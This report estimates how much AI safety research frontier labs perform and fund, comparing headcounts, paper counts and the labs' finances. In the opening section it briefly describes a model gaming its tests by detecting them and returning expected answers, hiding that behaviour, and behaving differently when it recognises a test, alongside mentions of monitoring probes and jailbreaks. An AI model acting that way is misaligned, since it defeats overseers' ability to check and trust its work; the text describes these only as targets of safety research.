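# The Share of AI Safety Research Done and Paid For by Frontier AI Labs

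## What is being measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A handful of large AI companies employ many of the researchers and pay them out of sales and investors' money. Nobody publishes an audited figure for these companies' share of the world's safety research. Estimates run from about a tenth to well over half, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimators counted.

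Three kinds of work make up most of the field. The first, alignment, is the attempt to make a model behave as its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose a company trains a model to write software by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. An alignment researcher looks for a change in the training that removes this behaviour, then checks that the model has not just become better at hiding it.

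Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A researcher might record the model's internal activity while it reads some requests that are obviously tests and others that look real, find the pattern that separates them, suppress it, and see whether the model then behaves worse. Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do. In a typical exercise, evaluators put a model on a sealed-off computer network, ask it to break into a protected machine, and record how far it gets without help.

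People do this work in four settings. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits include METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to use a model safely without being sure of its aims. Universities contribute professors and doctoral students, many of whom spend only part of their time on safety. Governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

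### The share as a fraction

Call the amount of safety research inside frontier labs L, and the amount everywhere else O. The labs' share is then

L / (L + O)

In an imaginary field with 400 researchers in labs and 600 outside, the labs' share is 400 / 1,000, or 40%. The table shows how that share changes.

| Change | L | O | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| L doubles | 800 | 600 | 57% |
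| O doubles | 400 | 1,200 | 25% |
| Both double | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| 100 outside researchers reclassified as lab staff | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 100 extra people counted, all at labs | 500 | 600 | 45% |

Doubling L doubles the ratio of L to O but less than doubles the share, because lab researchers are counted in both the numerator and the denominator. A share that is already high grows proportionally less. Doubling L raises a 10% share to 18%, but a 90% share only to 95%.

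The share is also quite sensitive to errors in the counts. If each count could be off by a factor of two, L could lie anywhere from 200 to 800 and O anywhere from 300 to 1,200. The share could then be as low as 14% or as high as 73%, which covers most of the range of existing estimates. Errors of this size are plausible, given how much published headcounts disagree.

### Who performs it and who pays

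"The labs' share of safety research" can mean the share that labs perform or the share they pay for. A lab pays for research it does not perform when it gives a university $1 million to study deception in language models, and it performs research it does not pay for when a foundation funds a visiting researcher's year there. National statistics on research and development count performers and funders separately for this reason. In the imaginary field, if lab grants cover the salaries of 60 of the 600 outside researchers, the labs perform 40% of the research and pay for 46% of it.

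The choice of unit affects the share even more. The obvious unit is people, and the headcount share is the number of safety researchers at frontier labs divided by the number of all safety researchers. A careful count uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so five professors who each spend one day a week on safety count as one full-time researcher rather than five. Headcount is a good measure of who does the research but a poor measure of who pays for it.

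Anyone can check a count of papers, because authors list their employers. But labs don't publish all their results, and the count needs a rule for dividing a paper with, for example, two authors at a lab and three at a university. Papers also provide incomplete information about who paid for the research, because only some acknowledgements name a funder.

Both questions can be answered in dollars. The spending share is the money spent on safety research inside frontier labs divided by all the money spent on safety research. To convert headcount into dollars, an estimator needs the loaded cost of an employee, which is salary plus taxes, benefits, office space and other overheads. Computing power, or compute, is a separate expense, and for some experiments a bigger one than staff. The relevant part is R&D compute, which a lab uses for research and training rather than for serving customers.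 Outsiders can mostly only guess how much of it goes to safety.

Suppose each of the 400 lab researchers in the imaginary field costs $1 million a year and each of the 600 outside researchers costs $200,000. The labs then spend $400 million and everyone else spends $120 million, so the labs' share of spending is 77%. Including compute, at $400 million inside the labs and $40 million outside, raises that share to 83%, although the labs still employ 40% of the researchers.

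### Where the boundaries fall

Any estimate of the labs' share depends on what counts as safety research. The narrow definition covers research aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, including work on alignment, interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The broad definition adds work on robustness (making a system hold up under odd or hostile inputs), safeguards against misuse, and monitoring. The broad definition may lower the labs' share, even though labs have products to protect, because university departments have worked on robustness for years. Suppose labs employ 400 of the 1,000 people who do safety research under the narrow definition, and the broad one adds 300 people at labs and 1,500 outside. The labs' share then falls from 40% to 25%. An estimator who adds the 300 at labs but leaves out the 1,500 outside would instead get 54%.

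That mistake is easiest to make with staff whose jobs are close to research. Safeguards engineers build the filters that block requests for help with weapons. Trust-and-safety staff investigate abuse and close accounts, and policy staff write positions on legislation. Some of these people do research, but many do not. An estimator can defend including them or leaving them out, but the same rule has to apply to the numerator and the denominator. Counting a lab's policy team but not the think tanks that write about the same laws inflates the labs' share.

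The share also depends on which companies count as frontier labs. Everyone includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI train large models of their own, so an estimate that includes them should name them. Microsoft builds models and is also a major investor in OpenAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train strong models, but much less is public in English about who works on safety there. If Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers together employ 50 of the 600 outside researchers, counting them as frontier labs raises the share from 40% to 45%. Leaving those 50 researchers out of the count altogether gives 42%. The choice therefore makes little difference unless one of these companies has a much larger safety staff than outsiders suppose.

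Venture-funded safety companies are hard to classify. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, does not train frontier models, so as a performer of research it belongs in O. It is less clear who pays for the research, since a company like this may have labs among its customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced a safe superintelligence as its only goal, so one could count all of its technical staff as safety researchers, or none of them.

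### How the labs are financed

A lab is revenue-dependent when it pays for its staff and computing, including its safety research, with money from customers or from investors who expect it to have customers later. Anthropic and OpenAI are both revenue-dependent. Google DeepMind depends on its parent company, Alphabet.

Revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a report on the company's stock-market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute and charges for matching employees' donations. By the end of October, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81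 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in November, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* called the largest initial public offering in history. But it also has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reported that $451.6 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is above October's rate of sales. Anthropic could pay its safety researchers out of savings for a long time, but it would have to sell much more than it does now to pay for its computing.

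OpenAI's finances are tighter. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth then stalled after a weak start for OpenAI's newest model, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

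OpenAI had $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of November, about the same as two months before, and an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The annualised figure combines subscription income with a projection of a year's usage, so it is less certain than a quarter's actual sales. The company was also struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. An OpenAI spokesman pointed to growth in advertising and new business in cybersecurity.

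Google DeepMind has a richer funder in Alphabet, which had revenue of $127.58 billion and operating income of $40.58 billion in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). About half of the revenue came from Google Search and related business, so a bad year for selling AI models would not by itself wipe out DeepMind's budget. But Alphabet's capital expenditure reached a record $51.4 billion, and its free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, was negative $9.1 billion, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

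The main reason to measure the labs' share is to learn how much total safety research depends on their finances. If a slump led the labs to halve their safety research, the world would lose 5% of its safety research if their share were 10%, and 30% if it were 60%, unless outside funders hired the people who lost their jobs. In a boom, a larger share would likewise mean a larger increase in the total, and few foundations could keep pace with a company whose sales grew twelvefold in a year.

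### Two views of research inside a lab

People who worry about the same risks disagree about whether a high share would be bad. The argument for lab-based work is that lab researchers have more access to models. They can study a model before its release, examine its internal activity and change how the company trains it. Outside groups mostly work with models that labs sell access to, or with openly published models, which tend to be weaker. An outsider can document that a commercial model games its tests, but only the company can retrain that model to see whether it stops.

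Labs also see warning signs first. Anthropic's internal estimates suggested that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Rijo found this in the risk factors Anthropic wrote for prospective shareholders, but Anthropic's staff could learn it without a share offering.

The argument against AI labs funding safety research is that the company choosing the projects also has a product to sell. Research that makes a model more obedient or trustworthy pleases customers, so the company will probably fund it. Research likely to delay a launch is harder to get funded, and a company can turn it down without suppressing any findings. Outsiders wouldn't see that decision, which makes this worry hard to test.

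Anthropic designed its legal form partly to resist such pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation that must weigh stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of its board. Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that the company would have to either put shareholders' interests first or adopt a share structure that kept the founders in charge. Anthropic chose the latter, giving the founders' holding company 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which guards against impatient shareholders but does not reduce the company's computing costs.

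Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Other evidence is more mixed. NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) that the two chief executives made that call in September 2026 and that OpenAI was to delay its own share offering. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, and to take steps that require greater sacrifice only if the whole industry takes them too.

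## Counting the researchers

Most estimates of the number of people in AI safety are made by listing the organisations that do the work, estimating how many full-time researchers each one has, and adding up the results. The second step is the hardest and involves guesswork. Team pages give names but seldom say how people divide their time. LinkedIn profiles give job titles, which people write themselves and don't always update. Author lists on recent papers identify people who have done some safety research, though it may not be their main job.

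An imaginary university group lists a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and four doctoral students on its page. Two of the students publish only on deception in language models, and the other two do no safety research. The postdoc splits her time evenly between safety and a medical project, and the professor spends about a day and a half a week on safety research. The group has six people but only 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 FTEs working on safety. A wrong guess about a group like this could throw the count off by one or two FTEs.

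A wrong guess about one frontier lab can throw the count off by a hundred researchers. The labs have thousands of employees, outsiders have no list of which ones work on safety, and job titles barely help. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its leaders, Farquhar and Shah (2026), describe their openings in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* as "member of technical staff", a title that AI companies give to engineers of every sort. Outsiders therefore have to estimate a team's size from its published research, which will miss people whose work the company doesn't publish.

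### McAleese's count of the field

The usual starting point is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in his 2022 count. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, with some data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He then looked through each organisation's website, including its team page, as well as LinkedIn and its recent output, and made what he called "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs.

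The technical list covers 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, or 604 without the 25 FTEs at three organisations that have since closed. The printed table has only 69 rows, which add up to 629 FTEs, but its stated total is 645, apparently left over from a version in which McAleese had entered one organisation twice. For non-technical research, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489. None of these discrepancies changes the labs' share by as much as a percentage point.

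Sorting the 604 by type of employer gives roughly 130 in university groups, 50 in government, and 70 at companies that aren't frontier labs, of which Goodfire is the largest. About 260 are at nonprofits and training programmes or work independently. The remaining 90 are at frontier labs, if Meta counts as one. McAleese doesn't calculate the labs' share, but it follows from his entries:

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
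|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| These four together | 90 | 20 |
| Whole count | 604 | 500 |
| Labs' share | 15% | 4% |

Adding the two columns gives 110 lab staff out of about 1,100, or 10%. This is the source of the lowest common estimate, but it is a poor measure of research. Only about 180 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in the table are at organisations that McAleese labelled as doing research or forecasting. Many of the rest are at regulators or campaign groups, such as the European AI Office, with 50, and the protest group Pause AI, with 20. The table also has no entry for policy staff at Anthropic. The 15% is a better starting point for estimating the labs' share of research.

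The 15% share is nearly six times as sensitive to a missing lab researcher as to a missing outsider. With L lab researchers and O outsiders, one extra lab researcher raises the share by about O / (L + O)², and one extra outsider lowers it by about L / (L + O)². Here L is 90 and O is 514, so the changes are 0.14 and 0.025 percentage points. McAleese could have overlooked a whole university department without much effect on the share. Errors in the four lab entries would matter far more, and he had the least information about those.

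### Objections to the count

Several commenters on the post thought the lab numbers looked low. One was surprised at how few technical safety researchers it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese replied that he had read the labs' research agendas and output, and had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that his figures might be out of date because the labs had grown recently, and that he could be missing many staff who work on safety some of the time.

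Correcting Google DeepMind's figure to 40 raises the labs' share only to 16%. Part-timers at the labs could make a bigger difference, but no outsider knows whether there are 30 or 300 of them. If there are 300 and they spend a fifth of their time on safety, they would add 60 FTEs and raise the share to 23%.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that fewer than 50 people were doing technical safety research in 2016. By 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. If each new count finds people the last one missed, the current count is probably missing people too. The commenter suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

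McAleese explained that he had added organisations to the list, as the commenter suspected, and had also changed how he estimates past staff numbers. His old model started each organisation with one FTE in its founding year and grew it in a straight line to its present size. The new model uses the present size for every year, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

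That second change is enough to explain the revision for 2016. Ten organisations in the 2025 table existed by then. Their latest sizes add up to 108 FTEs, consistent with the estimate of "more than 100". Assuming that each grew in a straight line from one FTE gives about 34, consistent with "fewer than 50". The estimate could rise this much without anyone having been overlooked, so the upward revisions are weak evidence that the 2025 total is too low.

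There is better evidence that McAleese undercounted by limiting who was eligible. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university pointed out that he had counted people at AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics work on safety, some of them more or less full-time, without belonging to a group that uses the label, and the commenter suggested looking for more researchers at Chinese institutes. McAleese agreed and gave the example of someone who considers herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would omit her entirely. His 2022 count included an entry of about 80 people for independent researchers, academics and trainees outside the listed organisations, but the 2025 table has no such entry.

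An undercount changes the labs' share only if it misses a larger fraction of one group than of the other. If McAleese counted the outside researchers correctly but found only half of those at the labs, the labs' share is 180 of 694, or 26%. If he counted the lab researchers correctly but found only half of those outside, the share is 90 of 1,118, or 8%. The comments give reasons to expect both kinds of error.

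He also overcounted in places. The non-technical table lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. Cutting the entry to about six barely changes the 10% figure. The technical count includes 78 FTEs at MATS, Apart Research, Constellation and a group of London programmes, which exist largely to train or house other researchers. Leaving them out raises the labs' technical share from 15% to 17%.

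### What is known about the labs' teams

The labs' own headcounts would be the best check on McAleese's figures for them, and Google DeepMind has come closest to giving one. In 2024 a member of its safety staff said that its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. That range excluded everyone working on present-day safety or robustness. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. If they kept growing by 37% a year, they would have had 56 to 94 people by the summer of 2026.

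That is only an extrapolation, and the team's more recent posts give no headcount to test it against. It has also become harder to decide whom to count. In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment Team did much of Google's frontier safety work, which includes testing new models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions they need. That work has since spread across "a huge number of teams across Google", according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Counting only the team's members would miss this growth, while counting everyone now involved would include many people for whom safety is only part of the job.

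A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags, for instance, a request for help with a cyberattack. The interpretability researchers who worked on probes at Google DeepMind clearly belong in any count of safety researchers. But Shah and Farquhar describe putting probes into Google's products as a complex change that touched many parts of its infrastructure. The engineers who made those changes were doing safety work, though probably not safety research. It is also unclear whether to count Google's security teams, which helped build monitoring for the AI agents the company uses internally.

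Farquhar and Shah expect their safety team, too, to spend a growing part of its effort putting its research into practice. They say the team concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does. Someone using the narrow definition of safety research could reasonably count only this team.

*Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online review of technical safety research, lists seven safety groups at the company. Most would pass the narrow test, including those working on interpretability, loss of control and "amplified oversight", which means helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The seventh, Mitigations, bans accounts, trains models to refuse requests and defends them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. A broader count could arguably include Mitigations too, since McAleese counted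 outside companies that do similar security work, such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI. He counted only three FTEs at each of those two companies, but a team protecting products with as many users as Google's could be much larger.

The most specific figure for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. McAleese's figure of 15 a year later is almost the same, which gives some support to the view that it counts people working on the long-term problem. But OpenAI could have hired or reassigned researchers in the meantime, and Kokotajlo was a critic of the company estimating from memory.

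Anthropic's safety researchers are the hardest to count. McAleese gave Anthropic 40 FTEs, more than any other lab, and listed them all under interpretability because each organisation gets a single category. But Anthropic also has alignment researchers, and it has grown very quickly. The same table lists 50 technical FTEs at AISI and 31 at METR. The UK government may have had more technical safety researchers than Anthropic in September 2025, but McAleese would also have got these figures by counting nearly everyone at AISI and only the better-known teams at Anthropic.

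### Olson's count of the labs

A much higher figure for the labs appeared in March 2026, six months after McAleese's. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued that the leading AI companies invest little in safety compared with making their systems more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety.

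That works out at 3.4%. Olson's percentage compares the labs' safety staff with everyone else who works at the labs, so it doesn't measure the labs' share of the field. If every outside safety organisation closed, the labs' share of safety research would rise to 100%, but Olson's percentage would still be 3.4%.

Almost nothing is known about who the 373 are. Olson called her figure a "rough estimate" and referred to "safety-oriented roles", but according to Mentat, she neither defined a safety role in the column nor explained how she counted. The roles could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, trust-and-safety staff and policy staff, or they could be much closer to those on McAleese's list. Olson may have used a broad definition, which would have been the cautious choice for her argument because 3.4% looks small even if it includes people whose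 work is only loosely about safety.

The only breakdown covers two of the companies. Mentat reports a safety team of two or three people at xAI and roughly 200 at OpenAI. If the 373 includes both figures, about 170 people are left for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, compared with McAleese's 70. Two independent guesses at the size of growing teams could easily differ by that factor of 2.4. But the OpenAI figures, 200 and 15, differ by a factor of 13. No plausible amount of hiring explains that, so Olson and McAleese must have been counting different jobs.

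### Combining the two counts

It is tempting to treat Olson's figure as an update of McAleese's and put it in his table. His entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 85. Replacing the 85 with 373, and keeping his five for Meta, gives

Labs: 373 + 5 = 378

Everyone: 378 + 514 = 892

Labs' share: 378 / 892 = 42%

The labs' share nearly triples, from 15% to 42%. Changing only OpenAI's entry, from 15 to 200, raises the share to 35%, which is about three quarters of the increase. The figure of 200 comes from a summary of a newspaper column and has no definition attached.

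The 42% is probably based on a broader definition of the field for the labs than for everybody else. Unless Olson happened to use McAleese's rules, it is wrong as a measure of either the narrow or the broad field. If the 373 include policy staff, for example, McAleese's 480 non-technical FTEs outside the labs belong in the total, which lowers the labs' share to 28%. If the 373 include people who protect products from misuse, a fair total would also include their counterparts at ordinary software companies and security firms, and university researchers who work on robustness. McAleese counted only a few of these people.

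To cancel the whole increase, a matching count would have to include about 2,160 people outside the labs, roughly four times as many as McAleese listed. The share of the 378 people at the labs would then return to 15%. Reaching that number would take only a few hundred university groups of the size of those already in his table.

The dates also differ, though this matters less. Olson's figure is from March 2026 and McAleese's is from September 2025. At 21% a year, the growth rate of the curve McAleese fitted to his data, the outside count would rise by about 10% over those six months, lowering the 42% to 40%. Olson's figure may also be out of date, since Mentat notes that within days of her column OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026.

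The insiders' figures for Google DeepMind and OpenAI suggest that Olson's figure is too high for narrow safety research, rather than McAleese's being far too low. Both date from 2024, but they are much nearer to McAleese's than to hers. If, by mid-2026, Google DeepMind had the extrapolated 56 to 94 people on such work, OpenAI had between Kokotajlo's 16 and 30, and Anthropic had 40 to 80 (the upper figure assumes McAleese missed half of its researchers), then adding Meta's five gives 117 to 209 people, or a share of 19% to 29%. Growth outside the labs since September 2025 would lower that share by two or three percentage points.

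This range depends on guesses, especially for Anthropic. It still seems a better estimate for the narrow field than 42%, because it counts lab researchers by roughly the same test McAleese used for everyone else. It also suggests that his own figure of 15% is somewhat low, unless he also missed a great many researchers outside the labs.

### The wider estimate of a few thousand people

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and encourages people to work on risks from AI, says the total of 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Its *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people" focus their work on the most important risks from AGI. It does not break that figure down by employer or show how it was reached, so the figure cannot be used to calculate the labs' share.

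Combining it with Olson's count of 373 people at the labs gives them a rough share of 19% if the field has 2,000 people, 12% if it has 3,000, and 9% if it has 4,000. Each of these totals is fixed, so a higher count for the labs means fewer people outside them, whereas replacing 85 with 373 in McAleese's table also made the field bigger.

These percentages mix definitions too. 80,000 Hours counts people whose main concern is severe risk, while the 373 may include some who work mainly on spam and scams. Excluding them would lower the labs' share further. But the "few thousand" presumably include policy researchers and advocates, as the 1,100 do. Counting only technical researchers would reduce the total and raise the labs' share.

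The organisation's earlier estimate is a reason not to rely too heavily on the new one. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the organisation's estimate from 300 FTEs to 400. The field has certainly grown since then, but the wording has also loosened, from FTEs working "directly" on existential risk to people focusing on the most important risks. Some of the increase from 400 to a few thousand must come from this broader definition.

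A count can easily miss university researchers who work on deception in language models but belong to a computer science department with no safety centre. There could well be a thousand such people, including doctoral students and researchers in China. Adding 1,000 outsiders to McAleese's technical count would cut the labs' share from 15% to 6%. Adding them to the higher estimate of 117 to 209 lab researchers would give 7% to 12%. But people who study safety only part of the time would first need to be converted to full-time equivalents, so 1,000 people might amount to 300 or 400 full-time researchers, and the labs' share would fall by less.

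Counting FTEs also gives every researcher equal weight, whatever equipment they have, and leaves out the AI agents that now do some of the work. A lab researcher with a large compute budget may run several times as many experiments as a doctoral student.

### Headcount shares by counting rule

The table below applies the different rules to the same few numbers. Unless otherwise noted, the outside count is McAleese's, Meta counts as a lab, and the figures cover only technical staff.

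| Counting rule | Lab staff | Total | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count as published | 90 | 604 | 15% |
| Non-technical staff added | 110 | 1,104 | 10% |
| Training and hosting organisations left out | 90 | 526 | 17% |
| Outside researchers doubled | 90 | 1,118 | 8% |
| Lab researchers doubled | 180 | 694 | 26% |
| Lab teams re-estimated for 2026, narrow definition | 117–209 | 631–723 | 19–29% |
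| OpenAI raised from 15 to 200 | 275 | 789 | 35% |
| Olson's 373 in place of the three labs' 85 | 378 | 892 | 42% |
| Olson's 373, with non-technical staff counted outside | 378 | 1,372 | 28% |
| Olson's 373 out of 2,000 to 4,000 people of all kinds, without Meta | 373 | 2,000–4,000 | 9–19% |

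## Checking the count against published papers

Counting papers avoids guessing how people inside an organisation spend their time. It also includes university researchers whom McAleese's list of safety organisations left out. But a paper count is a poor measure of effort, because one paper may take two people three months and another may take twenty people two years.

Anyone making such a count has to collect the papers, decide which ones are about safety, and assign those to organisations. Collecting is mostly mechanical, and the labs' share depends far more on the other two steps.

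### Safety papers at three conferences

The most useful dataset for this purpose, released in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety of advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

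| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so any total over the whole period mostly describes the last two years.

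Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same curve in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, while testing whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both classifications used DeepSeek models and similar definitions, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Silva then ran a second pass, with a longer prompt, which kept a paper only if safety was at least as important to it as any other goal, and only 69% of the candidates passed. Silva had told the model to keep doubtful cases in the first pass, so a smaller share of the three-conference dataset would probably fail such a check. If the same share failed, about 1,600 real safety papers would remain.

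The definition of safety affects the count more than the model's mistakes do. Silva compared these labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who counted robustness, uncertainty and all work on explaining models as safety. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, only 27% were in Silva's safety class. Nearly all the rest were in reliability, general machine learning or ethics.

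### The labs' share of those papers

To find out which organisations were involved in each safety paper, the makers of the three-conference dataset searched its first page and acknowledgements for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name appeared as an author's employer, in thanks or in passing, and picked the organisation that appeared to have led the work. A company counts as leading a paper only if its own staff led the work, so one Google DeepMind author among several from a university isn't enough.

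The rule is looser for everyone else. Fellowship programmes such as MATS get credit for a paper even if only the acknowledgements mention them, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, gets credit for some papers that its members merely co-wrote or mentored. On this basis, MATS counts as the lead on 48 papers, Mila on 46 and Google DeepMind on 42.

Counting every paper with at least one author from a lab changes the order completely. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Much of the difference comes from lab researchers who co-write or mentor work led elsewhere. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found a similar pattern outside safety. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, they examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences and found that academics led most of the 1,919 that company and university researchers wrote together.

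The three labs' counts add up to

107 + 74 + 51 = 232

A paper with authors at two labs appears twice in that sum, so the labs have at most 232 different papers between them. The makers of the dataset could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, so the labs' share is at most 232 / 2,300, or 10%. But only about 600 of those papers had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the makers' list, and the labs' share of those 600 could be as high as 39%.

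The minimum is 107 different papers, which would be the total if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a Google DeepMind author. Google DeepMind came third among the organisations leading papers, so neither of the other two labs can have led more than 42.

| Which papers count as the labs' | Number | Share of 2,300 safety papers | Share of 600 linked papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lab author, no overlap between labs | 232 | 10% | 39% |
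| Any lab author, complete overlap | 107 | 5% | 18% |
| Led by a lab | 42–126 | 2–5% | 7–21% |

The 10% ceiling may be slightly too low. The dataset's makers think they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the labs' share to 11%. Classifying papers more strictly could raise it further, to just under 15% if only 1,600 of the papers are really about safety and those include every lab paper.

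Counting every paper with a lab author overstates the labs' share, since a paper with one lab author out of eight counts in full. Suppose Google DeepMind's staff made up 80% of the authors on the 42 papers they led and 20% on the other 65. Splitting the credit by author would then give the company about 47 papers instead of 107. If the same ratio held at the other two labs, the three labs' total would fall from 232 to about 100, or 4% of all the safety papers.

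The choice between 2,300 and 600 papers matters more than any of this. The 600 are roughly the output of the field that McAleese counted, plus work that the field's usual funders supported. The 2,300 include any paper on the subject accepted at one of these conferences. The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation or funder has fallen. It was 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 with retrievable text), and the totals imply that it was about a third from 2019 to 2025.

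This drift can lower the labs' share of all papers even if their share among safety organisations stays the same. If the labs had 39% of the linked papers throughout, they would have had about 174 of the 1,346 papers up to 2025 (13%), but only 58 of the 954 in 2026 (6%).

The unlinked papers are good evidence that McAleese missed many people outside the labs, and that a headcount share of 15% is therefore too high for a field that includes them, but they don't show how much too high. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks and then returns to image recognition adds a paper to the count but very little to the number of full-time researchers. Some of the papers may also have little to do with severe risks. The dataset's makers didn't score them for this because they found that language models did it poorly.

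The labs' share can be much smaller under a broader definition of safety research. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data group at Georgetown University, used a definition meant to capture everything "in the ballpark" and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, American authors contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000. No company had more than 363. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among the top ten companies, so each had at most 76, the number for tenth-placed Baidu. The three labs therefore had at most 363 + 76 + 76 = 515 identified articles, or less than 1% of the total. Some articles lack information about employers, but no plausible correction would bring the share close to 10%.

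### What the labs publish on

The standard account of the labs' own safety papers, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), is now two years old. It covers papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that appeared on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or whose first author worked at one of them. It includes only research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted the 80 papers that qualified into nine approaches and listed two more for which they found no lab papers.

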